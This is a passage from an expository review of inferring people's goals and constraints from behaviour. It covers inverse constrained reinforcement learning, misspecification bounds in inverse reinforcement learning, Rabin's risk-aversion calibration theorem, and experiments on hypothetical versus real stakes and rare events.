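Another group of methods looks for constraints, which are things a person must not or cannot do. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known reward, such as reaching a goal by a short route, and use a form of the Boltzmann rule to calculate each route's probability without constraints. They then look for the constraint that best explains the routes people actually took.

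If a constraint rules out routes with a total probability of $q$, each remaining route becomes $1/(1-q)$ times as probable. With $N$ observed routes, the data become $1/(1-q)^N$ times as probable, which is the same expression as for the vase. The best constraint therefore rules out routes with the highest total probability without ruling out any observed route.

Scobee and Sastry tested this on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, using a reward learned from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The method found the obstacle but missed some of its squares and wrongly marked three clear ones. In a simulated grid with the goal to the right of the start, the method failed to find a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. That move would have been rare even without the ban, so $q$ was close to zero and observing 100 routes did not help.

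Without limits, the method would infer that everything nobody did was forbidden, since this gives the highest likelihood. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple constraint at a time and stopping when the next would improve the fit too little. The method also requires every observed route to satisfy the constraint, so a single violation would lead it to infer a weaker rule or none.

Later work developed this into a field called inverse constrained reinforcement learning. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extended Scobee and Sastry's formulation to continuous settings, using a neural network to estimate which actions are allowed. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) observe experts doing several tasks in the same environment. A cook who makes toast and washes dishes without breaking a plate gives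 more evidence that breaking plates is forbidden than one who only makes toast. But Kim and colleagues accept that if two possible constraints differ only in states the expert never visits, it is unclear how to choose between them. Their condition for identifying the constraint exactly requires as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions, which is 648 for a nine-by-nine grid with eight possible moves.

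Most of these methods take the reward as known. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that researchers do this because many combinations of rewards and constraints fit the same behaviour. That is reasonable for a robot with a fixed task, but someone trying to infer a person's goals doesn't know the reward.

The methods also assume that people pursue their goals well. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) suggests that, given flawed behaviour, its method would learn whatever constraints made that behaviour optimal. For example, Alice put off her paper until the ninth day. If a method accounted for how much she wanted to finish it, but not for her procrastination, it might infer a constraint that prohibited her from starting earlier.

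An observer may correctly infer that someone has an aversion but misjudge its strength. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the shortest route to a goal is worth 10 and passes through a certain place, while a detour is worth 9. An expert always takes the detour. She may regard the place as forbidden, or she may dislike it enough to lower the shortest route's value to her by, say, 2. Both explanations predict the detour. If the detour's value then falls to 7, someone who regards the place as forbidden still takes the detour, but someone with a dislike of 2 takes the shortest route, which is worth 8 to her. The expert's past behaviour shows only that avoiding the place is worth more than 1 to her, and for a decisive choice the observer needs to know how much more.

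### Never wanted to, never could, never had occasion to

Suppose a woman has never borrowed money from her sister. She may hate the idea of owing money to family, her sister may have had nothing to lend, or she may never have been short of money. The record is the same in all three cases. If she then loses her job while her sister has savings, she won't ask for a loan in the first case, but she may well ask in the other two.

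Suppose an observer assumes that a woman with no objection to borrowing would have asked for a loan in 1% of weeks ($q = 0.01$). After 1,000 weeks without a request, he will calculate from the formula for the vase that the record is about 23,000 times as probable if she objects as if she doesn't. But if her sister had nothing to lend, or she never needed money, $q$ was zero and he can't learn anything about her feelings from the record. More weeks without a request would still make him more confident that she objects. Steinhardt and Evans warn that an observer who wrongly believes someone could have taken an action may infer that she strongly values not taking it.

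Constraint inference alone does not separate these cases. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h, because of a speed limit, and never accelerates at more than 4 metres per second squared, because of its engine. Their method treats both as constraints. A driver who bought a more powerful car might accelerate harder but still keep to the speed limit.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that the inferred constraint depends partly on the demonstrator's ability, even when the demonstrator has only one thing to avoid. A driver who wants to avoid hitting a tree must also avoid every combination of position and speed from which a crash is inevitable. She would drive the same way whether she objected only to the crash or to all of those states, so an observer can't tell which from her safe driving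 alone. In simulations with about 200 demonstrations for each car, the method inferred a larger forbidden region for a less agile car, given the same obstacle. A more agile car that avoided this whole region would be needlessly cautious. By analogy, a man with little money may refuse financial risks that he would take if he were rich, and an observer could mistake his caution for a lasting preference.

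*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes one recent method for supplying the missing evidence. The method uses safe demonstrations to learn how a robot moves, then generates similar behaviour that would have earned more reward. It treats the absence of this behaviour from the expert's demonstrations as a sign that it was forbidden. In simulations, the method learned safer behaviour than earlier methods that work from a fixed data set. But it assumes that the demonstrations are at least locally optimal and, in its main version, that the reward is known. It also generates alternatives only near what the expert did, so it offers little help with situations unlike any in the data.

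*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) instead presents a method for obtaining the missing evidence, which chooses start and goal points for new demonstrations that would reduce uncertainty about the constraint. Researchers can ask a volunteer to cross a room from a different corner, but they can't make a careful homeowner run out of money to see which bills she pays.

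## How small errors about behaviour become large errors about goals

Christiano doubted that even a complete record of a person's choices would be enough to find her goals. Mindermann and Armstrong proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it is not enough without assumptions that no record can supply.

One way to model a person is as a reward function and a planner, which is a procedure that turns any reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and output that behaviour.

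### One behaviour, many goals

A woman carries an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it is dry. Each pair below predicts exactly this behaviour. The last column shows what a helper who believed she had that reward would do if she lost her umbrella on a wet day.

| Her reward | Her planner | The helper's response |
|---|---|---|
| Staying dry, and not carrying things needlessly | Chooses what serves the reward best | Lends her a raincoat |
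| Zero for everything | Takes the umbrella if and only if it rains, whatever the reward | Does nothing |
| 1 for each action she in fact takes, 0 for any other | Chooses the highest immediate reward | Finds an umbrella, since a raincoat is worth nothing |
| −1 for each action she in fact takes, 0 for any other | Chooses the lowest immediate reward | Keeps umbrellas away from her |
| Getting wet, and carrying things needlessly | Chooses what serves the reward worst | Leaves her in the rain |

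If the observer can't rule out any reward, the possible harm is large. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues. The theorem implies that, whatever policy the helper follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the maximum possible in that environment.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any pair that fits already contains the behaviour, since running the planner on the reward produces it. A few more lines of code turn the behaviour into any of the three strange pairs in the middle of the table. For example, one requires only a reward of zero, and another only a search for the largest number. In any reasonable programming language, the programs for these pairs are therefore at most slightly longer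 than the program for the simplest pair that fits. The description of the woman who wants to get wet is also about as simple as that of the woman who wants to stay dry, because they differ only by two minus signs.

Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the strange ones. Saying which actions are mistakes requires information that the behaviour doesn't contain. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would have to specify how much of each price was error. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and people sometimes change their minds about them.

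This part of the argument is open to doubt, because the shortest program for a person's behaviour might itself represent her goals and how she pursues them. The sensible pair would then be long, but no longer than its rivals. A similar argument would count against using simplicity in physics, where a "law" that lists every event fits as well as the real laws do. But even if this objection succeeds, the description in which the woman wants to stay dry is only two minus signs shorter than the one in which she wants to get wet.

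An observer needs assumptions about what people want, or how well they pursue it, to choose between such pairs. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions. People must share some of them, because they often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. If we assume the woman is fairly good at getting what she wants, we can rule out that she wants to get wet, but not that she wants nothing.

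Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to infer people's goals with very few assumptions about their biases. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and trained a neural network to imitate the planner. Since this doesn't rule out a person who always pursues the opposite of her goals, they also assumed either that she is close to optimal or that the observer already knows her reward on some tasks. In simulated navigation, learning the planner sometimes gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the loss from this was much larger than the gain from learning. Shah and colleagues concluded that observers will need some knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

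### How accurate the behavioural model has to be

Most researchers assume a planner, usually the Boltzmann rule, and accept that it is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how much a slight error can cost. They write $f$ for the assumed behavioural model and $g$ for the process that really produces the behaviour. The observer sees the behaviour $g(R^*)$ that comes from the true reward $R^*$, and settles on a reward $R_h$ that would produce the same behaviour under the assumed model:

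$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

A version of the STARC metric measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, they rank all policies in the same order, and at 1 they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. A small distance guarantees that acting on one reward instead of the other causes little regret.

The assumed model is $\epsilon$-robust to the real process if it meets four conditions:

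- Any reward the observer might settle on is within $\epsilon$ of the true one.
- The same would hold if the assumed model were correct.
- The real process never produces behaviour that is impossible under the assumed model.
- The assumed model and the real process are in fact different.

Skalse and Abate found that, for the Boltzmann rule, an error passes this test exactly when the person behaves as a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would with a reward within $\epsilon$ of hers. A bias is therefore harmless if a small change in someone's goals would have had the same effect on her behaviour. Alice's procrastination is harmful because, if we assume she plans well, she seems to hardly care about her paper.

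Some large errors do no harm by this standard. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) had already shown that a wrong value of $\beta$ is one of them. As with the commuter, it only rescales the reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

A tiny error about behaviour can lead to a large error about goals. Suppose one commuter values the quiet road 0.01 units more than the fast one, and another values it 0.01 units less. With $\beta = 1$, the first takes the quiet road on 50.25% of mornings and the second on 49.75%. Their goals are opposites, at a distance of 1, but an error of half a percentage point about behaviour is enough to mistake one for the other. Excluding rewards that are close to zero doesn't solve the problem, because a reward can combine a tiny difference between the roads with large numbers that never affect the choice, such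 as 100 points for either road. Skalse and Abate prove that the problem affects every model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann rule. However small the error in predicted behaviour, such a model can't guarantee a distance below 1.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

Estimates of people's discount factor $\gamma$, the weight they give to later rewards, vary widely. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's value of $\gamma$ is wrong by any amount, the standard behavioural models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next.

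Their explanation uses three states, where a person can go from the first to the last directly or by way of the middle one. Imagine a student who can start work at once, which is worth 5 to her, or take a course first. From how often she makes each choice, an observer who assumes $\gamma = 0.96$ works out that the route through the course is worth 9.6. Many rewards fit this. The course might cost her nothing and lead to a job worth 10:

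$$0 + 0.96 \times 10 = 9.6$$

Or it might cost her 960 and lead to a job worth 1,010:

$$-960 + 0.96 \times 1{,}010 = 9.6$$

Now suppose her real discount factor is 0.95. The course route is worth 9.5 under the first reward, so she should still take it, but −0.5 under the second, so she should start work at once. An adviser who had inferred the second reward and later learned her real discount factor would tell her to skip a course she wants to take.

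Errors about how the world works have a similar effect. On an icy floor, someone who tries to step right slides right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One possible reward is 1 for each of those moves. Another is −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both make the attempt worth 1 on average, and both have the opposite signs for moves to the left, so they produce the same behaviour on ice. On a dry floor, where she always moves as she intends, the first reward is higher for going right and the second is higher for going left. An observer who sees her walk right on a dry floor, but believes that it is icy, can't rule out the second reward. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the assumed probabilities, even for a single action in a single state, removes the guarantee.

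These are worst-case results. The alarming version of the student's reward needs a penalty of 960 to explain a route worth less than 10. If the discount factor were wrong by 0.001 instead of 0.01, the numbers would have to be about ten times larger to have the same effect. An observer who could rule out rewards with such large values could limit the error. Skalse and Abate accept that a single bad case can fail their test, even when most rewards would pass. They suggest restricting the set of possible rewards, although the set must still include the true one. That is harder for decisive choices because they matter a great deal by definition, so an observer can't assume that all the numbers are small.

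### A guarantee, and what it assumes

Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion by asking a different question. They describe the reward by parameters $\theta$ and measure the error in the inferred reward as the squared distance between the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra log loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones.

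If $\pi^*$ is the person's true policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one, the worst-case distance between them is

$$d_{\text{worst}} = \sup_{\theta}\,\sup_{s}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot|s;\theta)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot|s;\theta)\big)$$

This is the largest divergence in any state under any reward, so a serious error about one rare choice makes it large. The weighted distance uses only the true reward, and averages over states according to $w^*$, which is how often the person visits each one:

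$$d_{\text{weighted}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim w^*}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot|s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot|s;\theta^*)\big)$$

A serious error about a rare choice has almost no effect on this average.

Their Theorem 2 is a negative result for actions that vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any data set, there is a true policy as close to the model as one likes, even by the worst-case distance, for which the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The observed actions are even the most likely ones under this policy.

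The proof works by adding a narrow spike of probability around each observed action. In Hong and colleagues' example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ determines whether she prefers low or high numbers. She prefers low ones, but is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny strip near 1. If the strip is a trillionth wide, she lands in it less than once in a thousand choices, so the model is almost right about her behaviour. But if the observer sees only one choice and it falls in the strip, the observer infers that she prefers high numbers. Hong and colleagues argue that this is unlikely in practice, because someone must design the bias around the data, and the data are not typical of what the person does.

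Theorem 3 is the good news. It says that, on average over data sets,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; d_{\text{weighted}}$$

The constant $c$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. It requires that, in every state, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least $c$ as the reward parameters change. Log loss is the negative of this logarithm, so it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.

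When data are plentiful, the bound follows from comparing the log losses of the true and inferred rewards. With the true reward but the wrong behavioural model, an observer's log loss is exactly $d_{\text{weighted}}$ above the lowest possible, so the inferred reward can reduce it by at most $d_{\text{weighted}}$. If the loss is bowl-shaped with curvature $c$ and the inferred reward is at the bottom, the squared distance between the two rewards is at most $2d_{\text{weighted}}/c$.

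Hong and colleagues say that strong log-concavity is a natural property of many policies. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding won't make her switch to vanilla. But they also give a simple counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where going up is the best move when $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the assumption is false could make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

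They also bound the weighted distance itself for particular biases. If the person's discount factor is $\gamma^*$ and the observer assumes $\tilde\gamma$, then

$$d_{\text{weighted}} \le \frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. This is compatible with the student's case, because Skalse and Abate put no limit on the size of rewards. But the bound is very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, an assumed factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.97, it allows a divergence of 500 nats. Guessing at random among five actions would give a divergence of at most 1.6.

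### The experiments

Since the bounds are so loose, the experiments are better evidence of how large the errors are in practice. Hong and colleagues began with three eight-by-four grids. A simulated person could reach a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava, and each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The observer assumed she behaved near-optimally and inferred which of 64 possible values, between 1 and 4, the goal had. The person underestimated the chance of slipping in one set of tests, so she headed for the goal too readily, and was short-sighted in another, so she settled for the waypoint too readily. In both sets, the error in the inferred reward was small when the weighted distance was small, and it grew less than proportionally as that distance increased.

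They then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations, and the researchers repeated each test on ten data sets. The same pattern appeared both when the simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways and when they hadn't finished learning the game.

To study real behaviour, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a simplified version. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the ten players together and treated it as the true human policy. They then moved the observer's model in steps from near-optimal play towards the network. The error in the inferred position fell as the model improved. A nearly correct model never led to a terrible inference along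 the way, which is more informative than the small error at the end, where the observer's model was the same as the policy that produced the data.

In all these experiments, the observer was trying to infer one number, which affected much of what the player did. The position of the landing pad, for example, matters throughout the flight. None of the experiments included a goal that influenced only a rare choice.

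Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error as the distance between reward parameters. Doubling every reward moves the parameters a long way without changing the ranking of policies, while two tiny rewards can be close together yet rank all policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues chose this measure over regret because some environments turn a small disagreement into a large loss. Their bound therefore limits the distance between the inferred and true parameters, but not how much harm the difference can do. Skalse and Abate further object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and leave open whether log-concavity usually holds.

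### Applying the guarantee to a decisive choice

A short calculation shows what Theorem 3 implies for rare choices, though Hong and colleagues don't include it. Take the woman whose employer offers her a much better post in a city where her family can't follow. Let $\theta$ be how much more she values staying than going, with $\beta = 1$, so she stays with probability $P = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Suppose she faces such a choice on a fraction $p = 1/10{,}000$ of occasions, and $\theta$ affects nothing else she does.

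On the other 9,999 occasions in 10,000, changing $\theta$ doesn't change the probability of her actions. The log loss is flat in $\theta$ on those occasions, so no positive $c$ satisfies the assumption, and Theorem 3 doesn't apply.

The theorem's argument can still be repaired, because it requires only the average loss to be bowl-shaped. The curvature at the decisive choice is $P(1-P)$, which is at most 0.25. Averaged over all occasions, the curvature is $p\,P(1-P)$, which is at most 0.000025. The bound's multiplier, originally $2/c$, then becomes at least 80,000. If she faced the choice on every occasion, the multiplier could be as low as 8.

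The same curvature determines how quickly data narrow down the estimate, even if the behavioural model is perfect. After $n$ occasions, the standard error of $\theta$ is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,P(1-P)}}$$

so the data needed for a given precision grow as $1/p$. Suppose the true value is $\theta = 1$, which means she stays 73% of the time. To get a standard error of 0.5, just enough to distinguish this from indifference, the observer needs about 20 decisive choices. If she faced one on every occasion, 20 occasions would do. At one in 10,000, the observer needs about 200,000. If each working day is one occasion, she would face about one such choice in a forty-year career.

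Suppose the behavioural model is wrong only about the decisive choice. She would rather stay, with $\theta = 1$, but under pressure from her employer she accepts the post 73% of the time. The divergence at that choice is 0.46 nats, so the weighted distance is 0.00005. Using a value of $c$ from an everyday choice, say 0.2, would put the squared error in $\theta$ below 0.0005. But with unlimited data the estimate would settle at $\theta = -1$, a squared error of 4, which is within the repaired bound of 4.7. The rarity of the choice divides the measured error in the behavioural model by 10,000 but doesn't reduce the error in the inferred goal.

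### When everyday behaviour outvotes the decisive choice

In practice, a model will often connect someone's goals to her everyday behaviour as well. Suppose the observer correctly assumes that a woman who cares more about living near her family is slightly more likely to leave work on time. Each unit of $\theta$ adds 0.05 to the log odds. This time she in fact prefers to take the post, with $\theta = -1$, and the model predicts that someone with that value leaves on time on 50% of evenings. She actually does so on 52.5% because she likes to avoid the traffic, a preference the model leaves out.

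If the observer used only her evenings, the extra 2.5 percentage points would raise the estimate of $\theta$ by 2 units, because the model has no other way to explain them. Her decisive choices pull the estimate back towards the truth, but they are so rare that her evenings carry at least 25 times as much weight. With unlimited data, the estimate settles at about 0.9. The observer then predicts that she would turn down the post 72% of the time, when she would actually do so 27% of the time. The behavioural model's error on a typical evening is about 0.001 nats.

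In this case, a better behavioural model does help. If the observer accounted for half of the effect of the traffic, the error in $\theta$ would fall by about half, and accounting for all of it would remove the error. Hong and colleagues expected this pattern, and other experiments support it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Chan and colleagues (2021) tested many models from behavioural psychology and found that wrong models could cause large errors in the reward, but less misspecified ones caused smaller errors. Hong and colleagues add that, in Chan and colleagues' work, an observer who knew a person's bias could sometimes infer her reward better than if she had behaved optimally.

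If the model included traffic, the woman's evenings would become useful evidence about the decisive choice. About 6,000 of them would be enough to estimate $\theta$ as precisely as 200,000 occasions did when only the decisive choice carried information. But this depends on the assumed link of 0.05 between leaving work on time and turning down the post. If the true link were 0.025, the observer would infer only half the true difference in $\theta$ from any real difference in her evenings.

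## What everyday and hypothetical choices say about high-stakes ones

An observer with no record of a decisive choice can extrapolate from the person's smaller choices of the same kind, or ask her what she would do. Economists have tested both methods with bets, because a small bet and a large one can differ only in the amount of money. When a patient can no longer speak, doctors and families often have to rely on what she earlier said she would want to decide about her treatment.

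### From small bets to large ones

Suppose a woman refuses a coin toss that would lose her 100 dollars or gain her 110. In *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory* (2000), the economist Matthew Rabin proved that if she would refuse it however wealthy she was, a standard theory of choice implies that she would also refuse some absurdly good large bets.

Expected utility theory assumes that a person attaches a utility $u(w)$ to each level of her total wealth $w$ and chooses the option with the highest average utility. She dislikes risk if each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, because a loss then removes more utility than an equal gain would add.

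Balter, Chau and Schweizer (2022), in *Rabin's calibration theorem revisited*, give a simpler proof than the original. Refusing the bet means that the next 110 dollars would add no more utility than the last 100 did:

$$u(w+110)-u(w)\;\le\; u(w)-u(w-100)$$

The last 100 dollars are also the least valuable part of the last 110, so they provide at most 100/110 of the utility of those 110 dollars. The next 110 dollars are therefore worth at most 10/11 as much to her as the last 110.

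Since she refuses the bet at every level of wealth, the same is true of every step of 110 dollars. If the next step up is worth $r$, then all the steps above her present wealth, however many there are, are worth at most

$$r\left(1+\tfrac{10}{11}+\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2+\cdots\right)=11r$$

Going down, each step is worth at least 1.1 times the one above it. The eight steps just below her present wealth, which come to 880 dollars, are worth at least

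$$r\left(1.1+1.1^2+\cdots+1.1^8\right)\approx 12.6r$$

Losing 880 dollars would lower her utility by more than any gain could raise it, so she must refuse to risk 880 dollars on a coin toss, even to win a billion dollars.

A less attractive small bet leads to a similar result. According to Balter and colleagues' figures, someone who always refuses a 50-50 bet to lose 100 dollars or win 101 must also refuse any 50-50 bet that risks 8,000 dollars, however large the possible win.

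She doesn't have to refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, either. *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory* (Harrison, Lau and colleagues, 2017) cites Rabin's example of a person who refuses an even bet to lose 100 dollars or gain 110 whenever she has between 100 and 300,000 dollars. If she has 290,000, she must also refuse an even bet to lose 2,000 or gain 12 million. Above 300,000 dollars, the only assumption is that each dollar is worth no more to her than the one before. By that point, 90 steps of 110 dollars have already cut the value of a dollar to about 1/5,000 of what it was at 290,000. Balter and colleagues' tighter bounds raise the 12 million to more than 23 million.

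Hardly anyone would refuse such a bet, so something in the argument must be wrong. Rabin thought the fault lay in the theory, and suggested that people judge outcomes as changes from their present position and give more weight to losses than to gains, a tendency economists call loss aversion. If a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain, the woman will refuse to risk 100 dollars to win 110 however rich she is, but she will risk 880 dollars to win anything above 1,760.

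Expected utility and loss aversion can thus predict exactly the same refusals of small bets by a person. But if she is offered a coin toss between losing 880 dollars and gaining 10,000, expected utility predicts that she will refuse and loss aversion predicts that she will accept. Watching her refuse more small bets would not show which theory was right.

### Disputes about the premise

Rabin's critics accept the mathematics but doubt that anyone refuses the small bet over such a wide range of wealth. Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006), in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, point out that refusing a bet over a range of wealth implies a minimum level of risk aversion. They argue that the absurd results appear only at levels of risk aversion that researchers don't find in people.

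Economists often measure risk aversion with a coefficient that is 0 for someone who cares only about the average outcome, and 1 for someone who gets the same benefit from every doubling of her wealth. A woman with a coefficient of 1 and 1,000 dollars will narrowly refuse to risk losing 100 dollars to win 110. If she has 300,000 dollars, she will refuse only if her coefficient is about 270 or higher. Someone with a more ordinary coefficient would accept the small bet once she was rich, so the theorem would not apply to her.

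Harrison and colleagues tested Rabin's premise on 590 students at Georgia State University. Each student made 28 choices between a sure amount and a gamble that paid slightly more on average. One choice was between 15 dollars and an even chance of 7 or 25, and another was between 135 dollars and an even chance of 127 or 145. Both gambles risk a loss of 8 dollars for a gain of 10, but the student is 120 dollars richer in the second. In the researchers' preferred statistical model, the probability of taking the sure amount fell from 68% at 15 dollars to 33% at 135. They concluded that the premise is false for students like these and made no claim about other people.

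This result also fits poorly with expected utility. If utility depends on total wealth, another 120 dollars should make little difference to a student who already owns several thousand, yet it halved the probability of a cautious choice. The students may have compared the 8 dollars with the sum on offer instead of with everything they owned.

According to Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, Cox and Sadiraj argued that Rabin's paradox is a problem if utility depends on a person's wealth, but not if it depends on income, meaning the amounts at stake in the choice itself. Giving up expected utility while still assuming that people judge outcomes by their total wealth may not help, because Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general theories that don't assume expected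 utility.

Before predicting a large choice from small ones, an observer has to decide whether the person's utility depends on her wealth, her income or changes from her present position. Ordinary records of small choices don't show which, because the person's wealth hardly changes over the period they cover.

### Paid and imagined stakes

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, measured how people's caution changes as the stakes rise. They gave 212 people a list of ten choices between a safe option, which paid 2.00 or 1.60 dollars, and a risky one, which paid 3.85 or 0.10. Both options had a 10% chance of paying their higher amount in the first choice, and this chance rose by ten percentage points with each choice, reaching 100% in the tenth. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would take the safe option four times and then switch, so any further safe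 choices suggest caution.

The researchers then multiplied all the payoffs by 20, 50 or 90. Some people made these choices for imaginary money, some for real money, and many for both. When the money was real, the researchers picked one of the ten choices at random and paid out its result.

| Payoffs, as a multiple of the smallest | Average safe choices, real money | Average safe choices, imaginary money |
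|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | not tested |
| 20 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 90 | 7.2 | 5.3 |

With real money, people became much more cautious as the payoffs grew. At the highest payoff level, the safe option in the seventh choice paid $169 on average and the risky one $245, but a typical participant still took the safe one. Six of the 18 people at that level took the safe option in every choice except the last, where the risky option was certain to pay more.

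The size of the payoffs made little difference to people's caution when the money was imaginary. Of the 93 people who chose for both real and imaginary money at 20 times the original payoffs, 44 were more cautious when the money was real, 42 were equally cautious and 7 were less cautious. Holt and Laury concluded that people who face imaginary stakes "cannot imagine how they would actually behave" when the stakes are high, and that they usually underestimate how much they will avoid risk. Economists call this gap between real and imagined choices hypothetical bias.

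Holt and Laury's data also show that a curve that fits choices at small stakes can fail badly at larger ones. Two standard curves can match the choices at the lowest payoffs. Under the first, a person's attitude to a bet of a given size doesn't depend on how much she has. At 20 times the payoffs, this curve predicts nine safe choices. Under the second, multiplying all the payoffs by the same number changes nothing, so it still predicts about five. People made six safe choices. Holt and Laury found a more flexible curve that fitted nearly all their results with real money, but they needed the high-stakes choices to fit it.

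However, everyone in their experiment who chose for large amounts of real money had already chosen for small amounts, so the earlier task may have affected the later one. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, a comment on the experiment, with 178 students and payoffs ten times the original. The average coefficient of risk aversion was 0.37 at the original payoffs. At the larger payoffs, it was 0.74 among students who had first chosen at the original payoffs and 0.57 among those who had not. The larger stakes therefore explained a little over half of the apparent increase.

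In a second paper, *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury replied with an experiment in which most participants saw only one set of payoffs. When the payoffs were 20 times larger, the average number of safe choices rose from 5.7 to 6.7 with real money, but only from 5.6 to 5.7 with imaginary money. The order of the tasks may have exaggerated the original result, but it doesn't explain the difference between real and imaginary stakes.

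Other researchers have found that payment matters less. *On the Role of Monetary Incentives in Risk Preference Elicitation Experiments* (2023) compared paid and unpaid choices by private investors, professional investors and students in four standard tasks and found no significant differences in behaviour.

But this isn't enough to show that people can predict their own behaviour at high stakes. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (2026) points out that real and imaginary choices can be the same on average and still respond differently to whatever a researcher changes. In Holt and Laury's second experiment, people facing the lowest payoffs made an average of 5.7 safe choices with real money and 5.6 with imaginary money. A researcher who tested only those payoffs would have concluded that asking people works as well as paying them,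 but raising the payoffs had ten times as much effect when the money was real.

The largest prize in any of Holt and Laury's experiments was $346.50, and nobody could lose their own savings. The results are strong evidence that caution can grow with the stakes over that range, but we can't infer from them how much further it grows when someone is deciding whether to sell a house.

### Risks that people know only from experience

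In all these experiments, the researchers told people the odds, but in daily life people often have to learn the odds from experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, call a choice made with stated odds a decision from description and a choice made with learned odds a decision from experience. Someone who reads the leaflet in a medicine packet can decide from description, but someone deciding whether to back up a hard drive or cross a busy road usually has only experience to go on.

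People give rare events too much weight when they read a description of the odds, but tend to behave as if they gave them too little when they learn from experience, according to the research summarised in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013).

Part of the reason may be statistical. Suppose one option always costs a dollar, and another has a 1 in 20 chance of costing 20 dollars and otherwise costs nothing. The average cost is the same. But after trying the second option ten times, 60% of people will never have seen the loss, and will have good reason to think it is free.

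Fox and Hadar suggested that this kind of sampling error explains why people choose differently from experience than from description. If so, people who have met a rare outcome about as often as its true odds predict should usually overweight it, just as people who have read those odds do. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error is only part of the explanation, which would mean that some people who have met the outcome that often will still underweight it.

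Inferring people's goals from their everyday behaviour can go wrong when they misjudge the odds of rare events. A photographer might decline to pay 20 dollars a year to back up a disk that has a 1 in 20 chance of failing each year. An observer who assumes that she knows the odds will conclude that her files are worth less than 400 dollars to her. But if ten years without a failure have led her to act as if the chance were 1 in 200, the observer can conclude only that they are worth less than 4,000 dollars. When the disk fails, she might gladly pay 2,000 dollars to recover them.

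The observer could instead ask her how much she would pay after a failure. But describing the failure turns her choice into a decision from description, in which people tend to give rare events too much weight. The money is also imaginary. Her answer could therefore be too high or too low, and the observer can't assume that the errors cancel out.

### Deciding for a patient who cannot speak

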